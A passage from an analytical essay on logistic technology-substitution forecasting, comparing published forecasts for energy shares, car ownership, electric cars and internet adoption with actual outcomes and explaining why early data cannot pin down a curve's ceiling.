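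Biologists also write the equations for absolute numbers instead of shares. If N is the number of units of one technology in use and M is the number of units of its rival, then

dN/dt = aN − bN² + cNM

where a, b and c are constants. The rival slows the technology's growth if c is negative and speeds it up if c is positive. *The Dynamics of Competition and of the Diffusion of Innovations* argues that old and new products often stimulate each other's growth at first. They may then enter a phase in which one grows at the other's expense, as predators do with prey, and end in pure competition. A forecaster who looks only at shares cannot see the first phase, because one technology's share can rise only if another's falls.

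Mustafin makes a different objection, that such models often overlook shortages of the inputs technologies need. Two technologies that draw on the same scarce resources can slow each other's growth even if they never compete for customers.

### Successive generations in a growing market

A new generation of a product often attracts buyers who never wanted the old one. Norton and Bass allowed for this in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, published in 1987, which combines the Bass model with substitution. For two generations, the numbers of units in use are

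S₁(t) = m₁·F₁(t)·(1 − F₂(t − τ))

S₂(t) = F₂(t − τ)·(m₂ + m₁·F₁(t))

Here m₁ is the number of potential users of the first generation, m₂ is the number of potential users the second generation adds, and τ is its launch date. F₁ and F₂ are Bass curves that rise from 0 to 1, and F₂ is zero until τ.

Suppose that m₁ is 100 million, m₂ is 50 million, F₁ is 0.8 and F₂ is 0.4. Without the second generation, the first would have 80 million users. It loses 40% of them, or 32 million, to the second generation and keeps 48 million. The second generation has those 32 million plus 40% of its own 50 million potential users, or 52 million. The total is 100 million, and it will eventually reach 150 million.

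Adding the two equations gives a total of m₁·F₁ + m₂·F₂, so people who switch do not change the size of the market. The first generation still disappears eventually, because its share of users falls to zero as F₂ approaches 1. The model therefore drops the assumption of a fixed market but keeps Fisher and Pry's assumption of complete substitution. It also needs a value of m for each generation, and forecasters cannot measure m₂ directly until the second generation has been on sale for some time.

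Norton and Bass tested the model by fitting it to part of their data and projecting later shipments. Its best-known application became memory chips. *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* addresses a weakness they had acknowledged. The original equations do not distinguish customers who bought the first generation before the second from those who went straight to the second. This matters for forecasting revenue because a customer who upgrades has paid twice.

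In *Modelling Market Dynamics of Multi-Brand and Multi-Generational Products*, Shi and Chumnumpan extend the equations to several competing brands and test them on Japanese mobile phone services. They assume that later generations replace earlier ones, but that brands can coexist indefinitely because each has its own group of customers. One brand can also help another, as when Samsung benefited from the excitement about the iPhone. Modelling these interactions takes many parameters. An earlier model that they review needed 16 to describe pagers, cellular phones and cordless telephones in Hong Kong, although none of these had more than two generations.

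### What the data must look like

The share-based methods require each unit of demand to belong to exactly one technology, so that the shares add up to 100%. Peterka's version of this condition is that buyers who have already bought one product must not buy the other. Energy data meet the condition well, because a ton of coal equivalent that comes from gas does not also come from oil. The percentages of firms that use each AI vendor may not meet it, because a firm can subscribe to several vendors, which can push the total above 100%. Shares of spending would avoid this double counting.

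As with two technologies, the forecaster has to define a single market, and can easily define it too narrowly. Mercure cites a well-known analysis in which cars replaced horses along almost perfect logistic curves. A critic objected that it left out electric trams and bicycles, which had influenced the spread of cars without taking over the market. Mercure warns that using market shares makes such omissions more likely, because a competitor with a small share is easy to overlook.

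The list of competitors also has to stay fairly stable. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) describes a market where it does not, using data on 3.6 million customers of a northern European phone company who used 8,928 types of handset from 2006 to 2014. New types arrived at a constant rate, and users typically replaced a handset after two years. For 27% of the 885 types with enough data, the number of buyers in the first six months closely followed a power law, growing in proportion to a fixed power of time. Early growth on a logistic curve is almost exponential. Logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves all fitted worse than a model in which people prefer handsets that are popular and recent.

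In such a market, each product's curve depends on later products that the forecaster has not yet seen. Grouping the products into a few lasting categories, such as smartphones and older phones, may make the list stable enough for a substitution model, but the model then cannot predict which handset or manufacturer will win.

The rule of discarding shares below a few percent applies to every technology on the list. *Comeback kids* gives a reason for it. The paper derives the smooth equations from a process in which individual units appear and disappear at random, so they approximate the total poorly while a technology has so few users that a few chance decisions can change its course.

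## How the energy forecasts turned out

The multi-technology model was tested mainly on energy. Marchetti and Nakicenovic obtained their roughly 300 close fits from 60 databases covering the world, single countries and subsystems such as electric utilities. They also extended the curves about 50 years ahead, and most of that time has now passed.

### The forecasts of 1979

The world data ran from 1860 to 1974 and covered wood, coal, oil, natural gas and nuclear power. Wars, depressions and price changes pushed the shares off their trend lines for a while, but they always returned. Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that it was as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock".

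Marchetti and Nakicenovic checked the model by refitting it to data from 1900 to 1920 only and comparing the result with the next 50 years. The curves stayed close to the data for every source except gas, which was about 7 percentage points off by 1970. That is impressive for a forecast that spans a depression and a world war, but it was a large error for gas, which still had less than a fifth of the market in 1970. The check was also not a true out-of-sample test, because Marchetti and Nakicenovic knew what had happened between 1920 and 1970 when they designed the algorithm to match past substitutions. Only the years after 1974 could provide a true test.

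For those years they forecast

- a relatively rapid phase-out of coal,
- an important role for natural gas for the next 50 years,
- a negligible role for solar, geothermal and fusion energy over the same period, because new sources take so long to grow, and
- a nuclear share of 6% of world energy in 2000, or 10% in a faster variant.

Some of the national forecasts were bolder, with oil virtually disappearing from the energy supplies of West Germany, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands by 2000. Marchetti and Nakicenovic found this result strange and asked what cars would run on. They suggested liquefied natural gas, hydrogen or methanol.

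### Forecasts and outcomes

The 1979 study gives few numbers for coal, oil and gas, but *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) compares Marchetti's original forecast from the late 1970s with the actual shares at the end of the century. The table uses its figures for 2000. The 2025 shares come from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). The 2020 shares of oil, gas and coal are the amounts BP published at the time, divided by the Energy Institute's total.

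| Source | Forecast for 2000 | Actual, about 2000 | Actual, 2020 | Actual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10%, and falling | 25% | 28% | 28% |
| Oil | 25%, and falling | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| Natural gas | 52% | 25% | 26% | 25% |
| Nuclear | 6% (fast variant 10%) | 7% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Solar | Negligible until about 2030 | 0% | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The nuclear forecast was very accurate. The world's reactors generated about 2,600 terawatt-hours in 2000, roughly 7% of world energy at the 33% conversion rate that Marchetti and Nakicenovic used. The accuracy came more from their judgment than from the model, because they based their guess at the slope on the plants governments had planned, reduced to allow for delays.

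The solar forecast also held up well for about four decades. *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2024) reports that in 1987 Marchetti expected solar and fusion energy together to reach 1% of the market around the mid-2020s. Solar power alone had about 1.3% in 2024. But it is now growing much faster than the old schedule allows. If a source takes 100 years to go from 1% to 50%, the log-odds of its market share rise by 0.046 a year, while solar's rose by about 0.25 in 2025. The model's users would reply that early growth is always too fast, and that solar has not yet reached the 2% or 3% at which they expect growth to slow.

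The forecasts for coal, oil and gas, which supply most of the world's energy, were badly wrong. Gas's share was half the forecast, and coal's was two and a half times the forecast. The national forecasts for oil were even worse. In 2025 oil supplied 42% of Germany's energy, 43% of Britain's, 53% of the Netherlands' and 54% of Belgium's.

The logistic forecast for 2000 was less accurate than assuming that energy shares would stay at their 1973 levels. According to the International Energy Agency, the world got about 46% of its energy from oil, 25% from coal and 16% from gas in 1973. Assuming no change would have given errors of about 9 percentage points for oil, 9 for gas and none for coal. The logistic forecast was off by 12 points for oil, 27 for gas and 15 for coal.

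Other long-range energy forecasts of the time also failed. Berkeley Lab's *EETD energy forecasting* summarizes a 2002 review by Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, which found that many major studies had overestimated how much energy the United States would use by 2000 because forecasters underestimated surprises. The review does not show which method was worse, because those studies forecast total energy use, while Marchetti and Nakicenovic forecast the shares of different energy sources.

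### The dispute over the flattened curves

According to Modis, Stewart was the first to point out, in 1989, that the lines had flattened. Marchetti's *How to Solve the CO2 Problem Without Tears* (1989) still forecast that gas would be the dominant energy source for the next 50 years. He expected gas to produce half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels by 2010, and nuclear power to have more or less exhausted its potential market in electricity by about 2020. He attributed the near halt in orders for new reactors to the Kondratiev cycle, a supposed economic wave lasting about 55 years.

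Neither forecast was close. Based on the Energy Institute's figures, gas produced at most 24% of the carbon dioxide from energy in 2025, even if all the gas was burned. Nuclear power supplied 8.8% of the world's electricity.

In 2000 the energy historian Vaclav Smil made the best-known criticism, arguing that Marchetti was wrong to think nobody could influence the system. Smil said that many forces had begun to reshape it after 1973, and that the world had moved from substitution to largely stable shares. In a later essay, which the German site Achgut reprinted, he listed the forecast that gas would supply half the world's energy by 2000 among several that had "failed miserably". He blamed the forecasters for ignoring how slowly energy systems change. This is a strange criticism of Marchetti, who had estimated that a new source takes a century to reach half the market, but was wrong to assume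 that this slow change would continue.

Fifteen years later, Smil still did not expect gas to become so dominant. Resilience's *Energy at any cost?* (2016) quotes his 2015 book on natural gas, in which he called this "quite impossible" this century because demand is already so large and will keep growing.

According to Modis, defenders of the model generally dismissed the deviations as "to be soon reabsorbed". Researchers at IIASA, where Marchetti worked, were still using the unchanged model in 2002. Devezas and colleagues add that an IIASA chart from this period stopped at the early 1990s, and that its author did not mention that the shares had deviated from the model's lines.

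Nobody said how long the shares should take to return to their forecast paths, so no data could have shown the model's defenders to be wrong. The defenders had some reason to wait, because earlier deviations had disappeared. A single substitution takes 100 years in this system, so a deviation of 20 years can look temporary.

Devezas and colleagues added the data from 1975 onwards to Marchetti's chart and found an "astonishing deviation". But they thought that the flat period was probably temporary, and that Marchetti might have misidentified the competitors.

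Modis, a forecaster who has used logistic curves for decades, then extended the data to 2020. The deviations in coal and gas had grown, and he concluded that the original picture was "unquestionably no longer valid". He thought only oil had followed the model, and even oil had deviated from its predicted line for the last 15 years. His assessment is more favorable to the model than the figures from Devezas and colleagues, probably because he used Marchetti's 1987 version of the chart, which drew on ten more years of data.

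### Why the shares stopped moving

The oil shocks are the most obvious explanation. Oil consumption grew by 7.8% a year before 1973 and by 2.2% a year from then until 1979, according to the Energy Institute. It then fell, and took ten years to recover. By 1980 the inflation-adjusted price of crude oil was ten times its level at the start of the 1970s. Governments and companies responded by investing in other energy sources and in efficiency, and coal, gas and nuclear power made up part of the loss.

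Marchetti and Nakicenovic had argued that the oil price rises would not alter the rates of substitution because similar price changes in the past had not, perhaps because the prices of the other fuels quickly adjusted. What happened after 1979 is evidence against their argument. However, the oil shocks can't be the whole explanation if Modis is right that the coal and gas shares began to depart from their trend lines in the mid-1960s. Smil dates the change to 1973, and Devezas and colleagues see the shares flattening from the mid-1980s, so it is easy to find an event that fits one of the three dates.

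Coal in Asia explains more of the error. Coal was the largest source of growth in world energy between 1996 and 2005, when China was industrializing rapidly. In 2025 China burned 56% of the world's coal. That year coal supplied 11% of energy in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 37% in the rest of the world. So the phase-out that Marchetti forecast for 2000 has more or less happened in the OECD, 25 years late. But the OECD's share of world energy supply fell from 70% in 1965 to 37% in 2025. Fitting a single curve to the world means treating it as one market with one timetable, although the fastest-growing countries had hardly begun to leave coal.

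Stalled nuclear construction only partly explains the forecast errors. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new* (2026) reports that the rise of nuclear power had cut the fossil share of world energy to 91% by 1986, when the Chernobyl disaster stopped further growth. The fossil share was still 86.2% in 2025. The stall helps explain why this share changed so little after 1986, but not the error for 2000, because nuclear power reached its forecast share that year. When Marchetti and Nakicenovic compared slow and fast nuclear scenarios, nearly all the extra nuclear power in the fast one replaced gas. A shortage of reactors should therefore have helped gas, but gas did far worse than they expected.

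Locked market segments are another possible explanation. Modis recalls Fisher and Pry's warning that some substitutions may not finish because part of the market cannot switch. Cars and trucks were locked into oil in this way. Devezas and colleagues point out that oil and gas have complementary main uses, with oil fueling transport and gas providing heat. A model that treats them as rivals for every unit of energy will overestimate how much of the market gas can take. Cars may now be becoming less dependent on oil, since more than a quarter of the new cars sold in 2025 were electric.

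Total energy use also kept growing, so new sources could expand without pushing out old ones. Dalrymple (2026) reports that coal, oil, gas, wind, solar, hydro and nuclear energy all reached record highs in 2025. Growth in the total does not by itself contradict the model, since a source's share can fall while its quantity rises, as oil's did in 2025. But growth removes some of the pressure on old sources. A country that needs more power every year can build solar farms and keep its coal plants running, whereas a country with flat demand has to close something to make room for them.

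Substitution is easier to see in electricity, where all the sources supply the same product, than in world energy as a whole, where jet fuel, heating gas and coking coal compete only indirectly. Creamer (2026), in *Fossil generation ‘substituted’ by renewables in 2025 amid electricity tipping point*, reports that fossil generation fell in 2025, while renewables and hydro together overtook coal as the largest source.

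### Regrouping the sources

Devezas and colleagues and Modis both tried to save the model by changing the list of competitors. Devezas and colleagues combined oil and gas into one source, because companies often extract them together with similar technology and move both through pipes. This gave a more regular pattern up to 1974. For the flat period after that, they added energy efficiency as a separate competitor.

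They measured efficiency by economic output per unit of energy, which rose by about 45% worldwide between 1970 and 2000. To get a fuel's adjusted share, they divided its actual share by the factor by which efficiency had risen since 1960. If that factor were 1.5, a fuel with 45% of the market would get an adjusted share of 30%, and the other 15% would count toward efficiency. With this change, the data fitted logistic curves again.

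Better insulation can replace heating oil, so the idea is reasonable, but the method would show a fuel declining almost regardless of whether anything was replacing it. Dividing a flat share by a number that rises every year gives a share that falls every year. For the years up to 2020, Devezas and colleagues also used official forecasts as data. These predicted that the fuel shares would stay nearly constant and that output per unit of energy would rise by 2% a year. In the decade to 2025, it rose by only about 1.3% a year.

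Modis redid the analysis starting from 1965, with five competitors: coal and oil combined, gas, nuclear, hydro, and renewables (wind, solar, geothermal, biomass and waste). On a log-odds scale, four of them followed roughly straight lines, and nuclear did so from 2012. He combined coal and oil on the grounds that they are the most polluting fuels, both are declining, and one tends to gain when the other loses.

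His version also changes the model by giving renewables, the youngest group, whatever share the others leave. The original algorithm gives that remainder to the oldest source still growing. His forecast for renewables therefore depends on extrapolating the slow trends of the other four groups. He fitted two of those trends to only the nine years from 2012 to 2020.

The good fit after regrouping does not rescue the model. Modis says he looked for combinations that would produce straight lines, so the straight lines are no evidence that he found the right ones. There are 203 ways to sort six energy sources into groups, and a forecaster can also choose the starting year, so it would be surprising if none of these gave a good fit. Devezas and colleagues grouped oil with gas, Modis grouped it with coal, and both had sensible reasons. Combining coal and oil also hides the original model's worst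 failure. After the oil shocks, coal took over some of oil's market when the model had forecast that coal would be disappearing, and the two changes cancel out in the combined share.

A grouping that someone chose after seeing the data can still be correct, but only new data can show whether it is. Modis used figures up to 2020, so the years since then are a fair but short test.

Modis used BP's figures, which counted each unit of hydro, wind, solar or nuclear electricity as the fuel a typical power station would have burned to produce it. The Energy Institute now counts only the electricity itself for hydro, wind and solar, which makes their shares much smaller. To make the figures comparable, the middle column below converts the Energy Institute's 2025 figures to approximately the old method, assuming that power stations turn 41% of their fuel's energy into electricity.

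| | Modis's forecast for 2025 | Actual, old method | Actual, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and oil | 54% | 57% | 61% |
| Natural gas | 26% | 23% | 25% |
| Nuclear | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Hydro | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| Renewables | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Total (exajoules) | 620 | about 646 | 600 |

The forecast for renewables was almost exact. Renewables had a 5.7% share in 2020 by the old method, so Modis correctly forecast a real change. The forecasts for the fossil fuels were worse than repeating the 2020 shares, which were 58% for coal and oil and 25% for gas. The errors were already visible in 2022. Modis forecast 57% for coal and oil and 25% for gas for 2022, and the Energy Institute's figures at the time, which still used the old method, were 58% and 23.5%.

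The forecast amounts were further off than the forecast shares. Modis expected coal and oil to provide 332 exajoules in 2025, and they provided 367. Oil accounted for most of the difference, providing 201 exajoules against a forecast of 175. The pandemic is a likely cause of the low oil forecast, since world oil consumption fell by 9% in 2020, the last year of his data. The world total was also above his upper error limit for 2025, about 631 exajoules. He had calculated that 90% of future values would fall within his error limits.

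His forecast that solar would overtake wind after 2024 was right to the year. In 2025 solar supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity and wind 8.4%, putting solar ahead for the first time. He had forecast 26 exajoules for solar and 24 for wind, and the actual figures, converted to exajoules, are about 25 and 24. This is the best result of all these energy forecasts, and it came from the part of the market that best suits a substitution model. Wind and solar farms sell the same product, neither industry had old plants to protect, and solar's share of the group had been rising steadily for years. The forecast also covered only five years.

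Modis says that only an event as unprecedented as a mutation in a species could push the shares off their projected lines, since the data already reflect ordinary policy and technical progress. That makes his longer forecasts easier to test than Marchetti's were, because a miss without such an event would count against him. He forecasts that solar will reach 53 exajoules in 2030, which would require growth of about 17% a year from 2025, when it grew by 30%. He also forecasts that gas will rise to 27% of world energy in 2030 and 31% in 2050, but by the old method its share has fallen by more than a percentage point since 2020.

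## How forecasts for transport and computing turned out

World energy changes so slowly that Marchetti's forecasts took decades to fail. Cars, computers and phones spread faster, so forecasts for them are easier to check. But most published evidence on transport consists of curves fitted after the substitutions had finished, so it does not test forecasts.

### Fits to the past: horses, sails and dirt roads

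The best-known fit is for cars replacing horses in the United States, which Nakicenovic (1986) reconstructed in *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*. There were no good counts of horse-drawn vehicles, so he used the number of horses and mules kept off farms. By this measure cars had 1% of the market shortly after 1900 and 50% in 1917. The substitution was complete by 1930, when the country had 23 million cars and 0.3 million non-farm horses and mules. These dates imply a takeover time of about 15 years.

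Nakicenovic checked the result against factory output of buggies and cars, where cars reached half the total in 1914. Production led the number in use by about six years, roughly the average age of a car at the time, so the two sets of figures agree. Both leave out trams and bicycles, an omission that Mercure's critic complained about. Nakicenovic drew the line more than 50 years after its last data point, so it was not a forecast.

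*Patterns of Change* (Nakicenovic, 1985), his study of the American merchant fleet, also mainly fits past data. Steamships made up 1% of the tonnage in 1819 and over 90% by the 1920s. Diesel-powered motor ships gained share sharply during the Second World War and were back on their trend line in the 1960s. They still made up little more than a tenth of the tonnage in the mid-1980s, and Nakicenovic projected that steamships would remain important until 2000. A national fleet is poorly suited to this kind of projection, because shipowners buy from shipyards around the world, and most new ships outside the United States already had diesel engines.

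Roads changed much more slowly than the vehicles on them. About 10% of American road mileage had a hard surface in 1910, half in the 1940s and 90% in the mid-1980s. The fitted growth rate is 0.076 a year, which gives a takeover time of 58 years. Nakicenovic found that new car components generally took 10 to 30 years to reach half of new cars, while new infrastructure and energy sources took about 80 years to replace half of the old.

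### Forecasts of the number of cars

The number of cars had no fixed ceiling, unlike their share of road vehicles, which could not go above 100%. In *The Automobile in a System Context*, Marchetti (1983) calculated that a forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to American car registrations in 1935 would have found a ceiling of 25 million cars and a takeover time of 14 years. The country already had 23 million cars, so the market would have looked almost full. In 1983 it had 125 million.

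Nakicenovic explains that analysts around 1930 mistook the point when cars had replaced horses for the saturation of the car market. The number of cars then kept growing at about 4.2% a year, the rate at which the total number of road vehicles, including horse-drawn ones, had grown since 1850. A forecast fitted to the number of cars would have been wrong by a factor of at least five, unlike one fitted to cars' share of road vehicles, which would have been right.

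Marchetti then fitted the same type of curve to the number of cars in nine countries. His data for the United States ran from 1950 to 1977. He called the fits "perfect" and concluded that the countries outside North America were very near saturation. The table compares six of his ceilings with rounded figures from national vehicle registers for about 2023.

| Country | Forecast ceiling (millions) | Cars, about 2023 (millions) | Actual / forecast |
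|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 21 | 62 | 3.0 |
| Italy | 20 | 41 | 2.0 |
| United Kingdom | 17 | 34 | 2.0 |
| France | 20 | 39 | 2.0 |
| Austria | 3.2 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Sweden | 4 | 5 | 1.2 |

West Germany had passed its predicted ceiling of 19 million cars before the paper came out. Marchetti refitted the last six years separately and got a ceiling of 23 million, but the country had about 30 million cars by 1990. The American ceiling of 200 million is hard to test because many Americans now drive sport utility vehicles and pickups, which official statistics count as trucks. The United States has about 100 million cars without them and more than 250 million with them.

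Marchetti knew the method was weak. He called fitting a curve with an unknown ceiling a "slightly fishy process", because the ceiling has little effect on the curve before the midpoint. He trusted his results anyway because the data had very little noise and takeover times were steadily shorter in countries that started later, down to 12 years in Japan. But smooth data are not enough to determine a ceiling, and a ceiling that is too low also makes the takeover time look too short. Japan's 12 years were probably an underestimate for the same reason as its 21 million cars.

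He also wondered whether the ceiling might rise over time. It seems to have done so, as incomes grew, more women learned to drive and households bought second cars.

### Forecasts of shares in transport

Market shares have a natural limit, but forecasts of them failed too. In 1983 Marchetti estimated that Japan had about half of world car exports and that its share was rising along a logistic curve. He forecast that the share would reach 90% by 1996 if no newcomers challenged Japan. It never came near that level. Japanese vehicle exports peaked in 1985 and then fell for a decade, partly because Japanese companies built factories abroad.

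Nakicenovic made a similar mistake with gearboxes. More than 80% of new American cars in the mid-1980s had automatic transmissions, and four- and five-speed manual gearboxes were gaining on them. He projected that automatics would shrink to about 70% over the next two decades. Instead, manual gearboxes almost disappeared, and only 1–2% of new American cars have one today. He did warn that new designs, such as microprocessor-controlled automatics, would probably change the outcome, which is roughly what happened.

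Two forecasts of travel between American cities, made within three years of each other using the same method, implied very different dates for planes overtaking cars. Nakicenovic expected airlines to carry almost 40% of passenger-miles within two decades, or by about 2006. Marchetti expected planes to overtake cars in 2025. A share that reached 40% by 2006 would have passed 50% long before 2025 unless its growth suddenly slowed.

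Nakicenovic expected almost all American cars to have catalytic converters by 1990, up from half in 1980. This forecast could hardly fail, because the law had required converters on new cars since 1975 and a car lasted about ten years. Fisher pointed out to him that such a curve reflects how fast people scrap old cars, not competition between technologies.

*Patterns of Change* also contains a good forecast, though for steel. In 1985 it predicted that electric furnaces would probably overtake basic-oxygen furnaces in the United States within two decades, and they did in about 2002. Nakicenovic based the forecast on economics as well as a curve. Demand for steel was stagnating, so scrap could supply more of the raw material, and electric furnaces can run almost entirely on scrap.

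### Electric cars

Electric cars are still replacing gasoline cars. In 2016 the research company Bloomberg New Energy Finance forecast that electric cars would make up 35% of new car sales in 2040. In 2020 the company, by then renamed BloombergNEF, forecast 10% for 2025, but the actual 2025 share was more than a quarter. These forecasts relied heavily on projected battery costs and were far too low.

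A simple logistic forecast of electric cars' share of global new car sales would have been far too high. According to the International Energy Agency, the share was about 4% in 2020 and 14% in 2022. That is past the few percent at which Fisher and Pry considered a substitution established. Between those years the log-odds rose by 0.68 a year. Extending that trend gives 50% in late 2024 and 56% in 2025, about twice the actual share.

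From 2022 to 2025, the log-odds of electric cars' share of new car sales rose by only about 0.24 a year. At that rate, electric cars would reach half of sales in about 2030. The early slope was too steep partly because the data combined countries at very different stages. China accounted for most of the growth, and electric cars now make up about half of new cars there but only about a tenth in the United States. Marchetti's single curve for world energy had the same problem. A forecaster could fit each country separately, but would have even fewer data points for the countries that have barely started.

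### Internet hosts

Computing has produced some of the clearest tests of the logistic curve, because researchers published their estimates. In *E-Market Infrastructure Planning and Internet Growth*, Samaddar, Nargundkar and Chatterjee (2002) modeled the number of internet hosts (machines with their own internet address). They fitted three curves to 70 quarters of data, ending in early 1999, and held out the next eight quarters to test them. The forecasts for early 2001 in this table are calculated from their estimates.

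| Curve | Variation explained | Ceiling (hosts) | Fastest growth | Forecast for early 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 99.81% | 101 million | mid-1999 | 76 million |
| Gompertz | 99.77% | 2.6 billion | early 2012 | 99 million |
| Exponential | 88.89% | None | None | 411 million |

The actual number in early 2001 was 110 million, already above the logistic ceiling. The logistic curve fitted the data best, but only slightly better than the Gompertz curve, which gave the best forecast. Their ceilings differed by a factor of 26.

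Samaddar and colleagues preferred the Gompertz curve, which forecast well for about ten years. It projected 962 million internet hosts in early 2012, and the Internet Systems Consortium, whose surveys they had used, counted about 890 million that January. But the count then levelled off at slightly over a billion and was still there when the surveys ended in 2019. The curve's ceiling of 2.6 billion was about two and a half times that level.

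The host count levelled off partly because the surveys could not detect devices that share an address. Samaddar and colleagues noted that the internet's main addressing system has room for at most 4.3 billion addresses, and they expected phones and other small devices to need their own. In practice many of these devices share an address, and the number of devices online kept growing long after the number of hosts had levelled off.

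### Internet users

The number of internet users cannot exceed the population, but forecasters could still misjudge how fast internet use would grow. Modis (2005) argued in *The end of the internet rush* that growth was slowing everywhere, at 68% of the population in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% in the rest of the world. He concluded that "the boom years of Internet explosion are over" and that significant growth in the rest of the world was a couple of decades away.

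A survey in 12 major markets supported the forecast at the time. Ipsos' *Internet Adoption Slowing* reports that the online population in those markets grew by 5% in 2005, after 20% in 2004. But the forecast was wrong within a few years. The slowdown at 8% had looked like saturation, and the fastest growth came after it. By the end of 2012, about 2.5 billion people were online. Even if that included everyone in the United States and Europe, about 1.4 billion of the 6 billion people elsewhere were online, or 24%.

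The technology analysis site Asymco got better results with the same kind of curve. Its *On the future of the Internet and everything* (2014) used data from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. The log-odds of Internet use worldwide had followed a straight line since use reached 9%, and use stood at 35% at the end of 2012. Extending the line put the midpoint in 2016 and saturation between 2030 and 2035.

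The share of people online passed 50% in 2018, according to the ITU estimate in *Are We Losing Momentum?*, so the forecast was about two years early. The gap between the curve and the data has since grown. The curve's shares for 2012 and 2013 imply a logistic growth rate of about 0.17 a year, which would put about 85% of people online in 2026. The ITU (2026) estimates 76%, or 6.3 billion people, up from 74% in 2025. At the logistic growth rate between those two years, the share would reach 90% in about 2036.

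The forecast in *Are We Losing Momentum?*, made with standard time-series methods, was closer than Asymco's logistic curve. It gave 70% for 2025, four percentage points too low, while Asymco's curve gives about 83%, nine points too high. The time-series methods had a slight advantage, because they had several more years of data and had to forecast only seven years ahead.

Both forecasts combine countries with very different prospects. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with only 32% in low-income countries, according to 王's (2026) Xinhua news agency report, *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*. Once most people in rich countries were online, growth in internet use worldwide depended on places where electricity, phones and data are less affordable.

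### Memory chips and phones

Memory chips are close to an ideal case for a substitution model because every generation does the same job, storing data, and each new one does it more cheaply. Norton and Bass assumed that the coefficients of innovation and imitation were the same for every generation, so a forecaster could use earlier chips to estimate how fast a new one would spread. Their projections of later shipments tested the model out of sample, though over a short period. The size of the next market is harder to estimate because it depends on what people will do with more memory, and each generation made new uses affordable.

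Phones are the opposite case. *The Economist* reported in 1999 that AT&T had asked the consulting firm McKinsey in the early 1980s how many cellular phones the world would have by 2000, and McKinsey had estimated about 900,000. McKinsey didn't use a logistic curve, but its estimate shows how a ceiling can move. The consultants considered the phones of the time, which were heavy and expensive to use, with poor batteries and patchy coverage. These faults disappeared, and phones later became cameras, maps and computers too. According to 王, 84% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone in 2026.

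### Why some forecasts did better

Forecasters did best when they knew the ceiling before they fitted the curve. Asymco knew its ceiling because the share of people online cannot exceed 100%. It made its forecast before the midpoint, at a share of 35%, and dated the midpoint to within two years. Marchetti, like Samaddar and colleagues, had to estimate ceilings from the curve, and most of the results were wrong by a factor of two or more.

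Most of the errors in the ceiling were underestimates, because people found more uses for cars, connected computers and phones after the forecasts were made. Steel furnaces and horse-drawn transport had a fixed function that the new technology took over. But a fixed function did not guarantee an accurate forecast. Makers of automatic gearboxes improved their product, and rival car-exporting countries could copy whatever made Japan successful. The logistic curve works best when the old technology cannot be improved enough to compete with the new one.

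Forecasters can't always tell when the midpoint has passed, so the sensible advice to wait until then can be hard to follow. Marchetti believed that Japan, Italy and France were close to saturation in car ownership. In fact, Japan had only about a third as many cars as it has now, and Italy and France had less than half. The West German refit shows that a few more years of data would not have solved the problem.

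The table lists the forecasts with clear outcomes. Two of them, the 1935 car fit and the electric car forecast, are reconstructions of what a forecaster would have found at the time. The table leaves out the fits to finished substitutions.

| Forecast | Share reached when forecast | Error in the date | Error in the ceiling or share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cars, 1935 | About 90% of the fitted ceiling | Growth continued for at least 50 more years | Ceiling at least 5 times too low |
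| Cars in Japan, 1983 | Near the fitted ceiling | Growth continued for decades | Ceiling 3 times too low |
| Cars in Italy, France and the UK, 1983 | Near the fitted ceiling | Growth continued for decades | Ceiling 2 times too low |
| Japan's share of car exports, 1983 | About 50% | Did not happen | Forecast 90% by 1996, never close |
| US electric steel overtaking basic-oxygen steel, 1985 | About a third of steel | None (happened in about 2002, forecast by about 2005) | No ceiling forecast |
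| Automatic gearboxes in new US cars, 1986 | Over 80% | Wrong direction | Forecast 70%, actual over 90% |
| Electric cars, logistic through 2020 and 2022 | 14% | Midpoint in 2024, now likely about 2030 | Forecast 56% for 2025, actual just over 25% |
| Internet hosts, logistic, 1999 data | 43% of the fitted ceiling | Midpoint about 8 years early | Ceiling 10 times too low |
| Internet hosts, Gompertz, 1999 data | 2% of the fitted ceiling | Fastest growth about 4 years late | Ceiling 2.5 times too high |
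| Internet users outside the US and Europe, 2005 | 8% | Growth came well over a decade early | At least 24% by 2012 |
| World internet users, logistic, 2014 | 35% | Midpoint 2 years early | About 85% for 2026, actual 76% |
| World internet users, time-series methods | 51% | No midpoint forecast | 70% for 2025, actual 74% |

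## Why early data do not fix the ceiling or the midpoint

A technology whose share rises from 5% to 12% in three years will pass 50% about six years later, provided that its ceiling is 100%. The two observations are no evidence for that ceiling. Logistic curves with ceilings of 60% and 30% pass through both points just as exactly, with growth rates of 0.337 and 0.401 a year instead of 0.317:

| Years after the second observation | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 60% | Ceiling 30% |
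|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| −1.5 | 7.8% | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| 0 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 15.8% | 15.6% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 26.1% | 24.4% | 20.7% |
| 5 | 40.0% | 34.5% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 76.5% | 52.8% | 29.2% |
| Midpoint | After 6.3 years | After 4.1 years | After 1.0 year |

A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of two to three percentage points at these shares. Telling a ceiling of 100% from one of 60% would take about four more years of surveys, and by then the technology would have about 30% of the market. Even this estimate assumes the first two figures were exact.

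In principle a third observation settles the matter. If y₀, y₁ and y₂ are three equally spaced shares, the only logistic curve through them has the ceiling

L = (2y₀y₁y₂ − y₁²(y₀ + y₂)) / (y₀y₂ − y₁²)

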